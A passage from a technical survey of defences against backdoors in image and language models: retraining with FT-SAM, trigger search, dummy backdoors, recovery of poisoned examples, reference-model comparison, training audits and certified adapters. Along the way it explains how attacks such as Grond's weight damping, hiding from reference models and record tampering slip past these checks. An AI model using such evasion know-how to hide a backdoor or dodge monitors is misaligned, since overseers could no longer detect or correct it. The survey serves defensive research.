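Even if thousands of neurons share a backdoor, an inspector could retrain the whole network, search for the trigger instead of the neurons that detect it, compare the model with another one, or check how the model was made. These methods don't require the backdoor to leave a compact trace, but they rely on other assumptions.

### Retraining every weight

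Unlike pruning, retraining on clean data can change every weight a little. But ordinary retraining often fails to remove a backdoor, because a backdoor that stays inactive on clean images causes no errors there to correct. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, five of the twelve standard attacks on ResNet18 still had success rates above 60% after ordinary retraining.

FT-SAM, the most effective repair they tested, uses sharpness-aware minimization. Instead of minimizing the error $L$ at the current weights $w$, this kind of training looks for

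$$\min_w \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le r} L(w + \epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a change to the weights and $r$ limits its size. At each step, the method finds the small change that increases the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error at that altered point. Suppose two sets of weights both give an error of 0.1 on clean images, but the worst small change raises the error to 0.9 for one set and 0.2 for the other. Ordinary training has no preference between them, while sharpness-aware training prefers the second.

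FT-SAM uses this process to correct neurons with unusually large weights, which tend to be involved in backdoors. The defender needs the network and some clean data. Xu and colleagues used 1% of the training set, or 500 images for CIFAR-10.

FT-SAM reduced the success rates of ten of the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 to below 6%. The other two, Narcissus and Adap-blend, fell to 24% and 22%. Clean accuracy dropped by less than three percentage points each time. But after FT-SAM, the Grond attack still succeeded on 80%, 79% and 77% of triggered images when the attacker had poisoned 5%, 1% and 0.5% of the training data.

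Grond probably resists FT-SAM because its damping removes the large weights that FT-SAM targets. The trigger alone doesn't explain this resistance, since AdvDoor used the same trigger without damping and fell to 1.2%. FT-SAM's success therefore still depends partly on a few neurons standing out.

Some backdoors also survive FT-SAM without Grond's damping. On the 200-class dataset, FT-SAM left AdvDoor at 98.9%, Narcissus at 83.4% and SSDT at 76.0%, while the other five standard attacks fell below 3%. The CIFAR-10 results therefore don't show that FT-SAM removes standard backdoors in general.

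A defender who doesn't know the trigger also can't check whether the repair worked. Even a repair that stops the original trigger from working can leave other inputs that produce the payload, as Abad and colleagues found.

Retraining often fails to remove backdoors from language models too. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

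### Searching for the trigger

A trigger produces the payload no matter how many neurons detect it, so a defender can search inputs instead of units. Hughes and colleagues tested this on language models, with a defender who has only the weights and an idea of the payload.

Their most successful method was also the simplest. They took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. Across 28 combinations of model and attack, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

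These figures are an upper bound on what a real defender could expect from the same search, because Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger in the candidate pool and inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. A defender who knew neither the phrase nor its position would have to search much more widely. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million responses, and testing all 576 million ordered pairs of those tokens would take about 86 billion.

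A trigger that ranks first doesn't always stand out either. When Hughes and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to label prompts as safe or unsafe, the planted trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also produced the attacker's label, so a defender would have had no reason to single it out. In the refusal test on the same model, the trigger ranked 345th.

Gradient-based search avoids testing every candidate. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the best-known method of this kind, starts with a five-token suffix and uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make a compliant answer more likely. It tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. Hughes and colleagues tested three gradient-based methods, and none recovered a planted trigger. The methods found generic jailbreaks, which make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

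To tell backdoors from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues propose a statistic based on curvature. They first measure how strongly the model's activations point along its refusal direction. They call this $B$. Small changes to the model's weights $\theta$ alter $B$, and the size of that effect depends on the input $x$. The statistic $\sigma_1$ measures how strongly a small change to the input can alter this dependence on the weights. For a candidate trigger $c$, they calculate

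$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}, \qquad \sigma_1(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x} \right\rVert,$$

where $x_c$ is the prompt with the candidate added and $x_\varnothing$ is the prompt without it. If $\sigma_1$ is 40 without the candidate and 8 with it, the ratio is 0.2. Their explanation is that a trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, so $B$ becomes less sensitive to the weights behind it. For other payloads, they replace the refusal direction with one for the behaviour in question.

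Among candidates that produced the payload at least 30% of the time, keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This is promising because the statistic doesn't depend on a few neurons standing out. However, Hughes and colleagues give the cutoff as 0.70 in their description of the method and 0.80 in their results. They also plot the planted triggers as one averaged point for each model size, which hides how much individual triggers vary.

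Triggers based on meaning are easier to find approximately, because related phrases can also activate the backdoor, but this makes the exact trigger harder to identify. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on phrases related to Joe Biden. In Llama-3.1-8B, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%. A defender could discover that something was wrong without learning which politician the attacker had chosen. But another of their backdoors makes the model negative about a particular person whenever a prompt concerns them, and a token search won't find that trigger unless the defender already suspects the person.

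One could also search the model's activations for a change that produces the payload, then work out which kind of input would cause that change. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports that this approach reconstructed meaning-based triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

If different backdoors use the same internal machinery, a defender may be able to remove an unknown backdoor by planting and removing one of their own. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this idea on chat models with jailbreak backdoors, whose triggers were words, writing styles such as Shakespearean English, or sentence structures. Lin and colleagues' defence also begins by planting new backdoors.

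They first measured the average change in activations that each trigger caused, using the difference of means described earlier. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, the similarity was often 0.6 to 0.8.

The repair has two stages. First, the defender gives the suspect model a dummy backdoor by fine-tuning it on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and 200 harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals. Then the defender trains the model to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic". The process took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor for models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

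Across nine combinations of model and trigger type, the repair reduced the unknown backdoors' success rates from between 55% and 93% to at most 7%. Training on refusals alone was much less effective. In Llama-3.1-8B, it left the three backdoors with success rates of 58%, 88% and 24%, compared with 1%, 7% and 2% for the dummy method. The models' general helpfulness scores mostly held up, although Mistral's fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 out of 10.

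These results don't show whether shared machinery is the reason. The model may instead have learned to refuse harmful requests with something odd added. Testing this would require training a model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" without first teaching it the dummy backdoor, and Iwahana and colleagues don't report that test.

The method also depends on guessing the payload. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one was a jailbreak, the jailbreak's success rate after the repair was still 62% in Llama, 48% in Qwen and 84% in Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different payloads, but the number of possible payloads has no obvious limit. They didn't test an attacker who trains a backdoor to cause unusual changes in activations.

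In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) ran a separate test of whether removing one backdoor also removes others. They studied six language models with eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. The backdoors changed the output's language, sentiment or capitalization, or made the model write a fixed sentence. They trained each model to ignore one trigger, then tested the other seven.

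In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing the backdoors that changed capitalization. A control model trained on text without triggers kept its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting wasn't the cause. But removing a backdoor with a different kind of payload hardly affected the two that produced fixed sentences, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE".

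Removal can transfer between different payloads, but not reliably. Bouger and colleagues find that it transfers when the two removals change activations by similar amounts across the model's components. A defender can't calculate this similarity for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires the backdoor's trigger. The researchers also planted most of the backdoors together using similar triggers, which may have made them more alike than two backdoors from unrelated attackers would be.

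### Recovering poisoned examples from the model

A language model may memorize the examples that taught it the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that tries to make the model repeat them:

1. Give the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings for choosing the next token.
2. Look for strings that recur in the outputs.
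3. Add pieces of these strings to ordinary prompts and check for three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger's tokens, the model becomes more certain about what to write, and its answer changes.

The defender needs the weights but doesn't have to know the trigger or the payload. The recurring strings also make the search much smaller than a search of the whole vocabulary.

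Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the first step on 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored versions of the small model Phi-4-mini. Some outputs closely resembled training examples, and the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model they tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

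According to Matsuoka, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code. AI News reports that it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare.

The scanner fails if the model hasn't memorized enough of the poison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to recover examples from one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of memorization. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not carry over to backdoors planted with a few hundred documents in a huge pretraining dataset, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. A trigger that varies or depends on context may leave no recurring string to find.

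### Comparing the model with a trusted one

If the defender has a model that doesn't contain the backdoor, they can look for inputs that the two models process differently. Simple comparisons produce many irrelevant differences because the models also differ in their ordinary training. Haselhorst and colleagues reduce these differences by fine-tuning a public model to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then score new prompts by

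$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{sus}}(x) \right\rVert_2,$$

where $h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)$ are the activations of the reference and suspect models in layer $l$. The training prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. The score adds up differences across all the neurons, so the backdoor can be spread over many of them.

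In eight models with planted backdoors, triggered prompts scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones on a version of the score that compares only the directions of the activations. A defender wouldn't have those prompts, so the scores of prompts that merely resemble the trigger are more relevant. These ranged from about 0.5 to 33 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. At the low end, a defender who happened to try such a prompt would probably notice nothing.

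Haselhorst and colleagues also ranked 518 groups of prompts by this kind of score and measured how near the top the backdoor-related groups came. A perfect ranking scores 1. With the formula above, the rankings for the eight models scored 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. An AI model that was given no information about any backdoor generated the prompts, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for a trigger such as enthusiasm for Harry Potter but less so for a very narrow one.

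An attacker could try to hide the backdoor by training the suspect model to match the public one on everything except the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues report that this didn't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues used similar training to try to hide backdoors from monitors. It reduced the average success of refusal backdoors from 39% to 9%, but sentiment backdoors still worked 68% of the time in the models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues didn't test these models with a detector that uses a retrained reference model, so this doesn't contradict what Haselhorst and colleagues found. Their results do suggest that some payloads are easier to hide than others.

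The reference model also has to be free of the same backdoor. If two developers trained on the same poisoned web page, their models could share the backdoor, and the comparison might show little difference. For a frontier model, there may be no trusted model similar enough to copy it, so large differences could reflect the frontier model's greater abilities rather than a backdoor.

### Checking the data and the training run

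A developer who has the training data can search it for the cause of a backdoor instead of looking for the backdoor's effects inside the model. If a scanner suggests a trigger phrase, the developer can find where it appears in the data and see what follows. Without a suspected phrase, the search is harder. When Grond's poisoned images made up only 0.5% of the data, the detection method described earlier missed most of them.

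The training data are useful only if they are what the developer actually used, and an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples. Records that nobody can alter afterwards would help. The developer could store a digital fingerprint of each batch of data and save copies of the model during training. An auditor could then repeat parts of the training run and check that training each saved model on the recorded data produces the next one.

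Spot checks could still miss a brief change. If an insider altered one of 1,000 segments of the run and the auditor repeated 100 chosen at random, the auditor would have a 10% chance of picking the altered one. Repeating every segment would take as much computation as training the model again. Even a perfect match shows only that the recorded data produced the model, so someone would still have to recognize any poison in that data.

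### Certifying something narrower

A supplier could instead prove that a component lacks one particular means of hiding a backdoor. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) does this for adapters, small sets of weights that customers add to a public language model.

Suppose the customer monitors the model's activations with a public matrix $M$. The monitor can't detect any change $x$ for which $Mx = 0$, but the adapter might respond to it. The adapters that Dahlem and Vieira study multiply the activations by a matrix $A$ and then by a matrix $B$. The supplier has to build $A$ so that

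$$A = CM$$

for some matrix $C$. If $Mx = 0$, the adapter's output is $BAx = BCMx = 0$, so it can't respond to anything that the monitor can't see.

For example, suppose there are two activations and the monitor reads only the first, so $M = (1, 0)$. An adapter with $A = (2, 0)$ passes because $A = 2M$. An adapter with $A = (2, 1)$ can't pass because it also reads the second activation. If a trigger raises the second activation by 5, the second adapter's output rises by 5, while the outputs of the monitor and the first adapter don't change.

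The supplier can prove that $A = CM$ without revealing $A$ or $C$, using a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof. Producing a proof took 6 to 48 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. The equation restricts everything the adapter reads, so the guarantee holds however many neurons are involved.

Dahlem and Vieira chose this approach because they couldn't tell honest adapters from backdoored ones by how much each adapter used the activations that the monitor misses. In GPT-2, the monitor they studied misses 640 of the 768 dimensions, and honest adapters use those 640 too.

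A certified adapter can still have a backdoor, because the backdoor can use activations that the monitor reads but doesn't flag as suspicious. The public model may also have its own backdoor. And the certificate offers no guarantee if the company running the model secretly uses a different adapter.

### What each method assumes

| Method | Assumption about the trigger | Assumption about the payload | Assumption about the attacker |
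|---|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM | None | None | Didn't suppress large weights during training |
| Token search | Is in the list of candidates | The defender can recognise it | Didn't make the model easy to jailbreak in other ways |
| Dummy backdoor | None | The defender can plant a similar one | Didn't train the backdoor to work differently from the dummy |
| Recovery of poisoned examples | Is a fixed phrase | None | Left examples that the model memorized |
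| Reference model | Some test prompts resemble the trigger or payload | None | Didn't plant the same backdoor in the reference model |
| Training records | A reviewer can recognise it in the data | A reviewer can recognise it in the data | Couldn't alter the records |
| Certificate for an adapter | Affects only activations that the monitor misses | None | Controls the adapter but not the public model |

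Most of the assumptions in the last column hold for an outsider who can only poison data. An insider who controls training could violate several at once, for example by suppressing large weights, training the model not to repeat the poisoned examples, and changing the records. Each extra step might weaken the backdoor or make the insider easier to catch, but the studies tested at most one such evasion at a time.

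Which methods are worth combining also depends on the trigger. If the trigger is an ordinary topic, a token search is poorly suited to finding it, but comparing the model with a reference model may reveal it because many normal prompts come close to the topic. Few normal prompts come close to a random string, but the model may have memorized it.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that activates when someone fine-tunes the model, rather than when a particular string or topic appears in the prompt. Searching prompts wouldn't find it, and a defender who tried to repair the model by retraining it might activate the backdoor.
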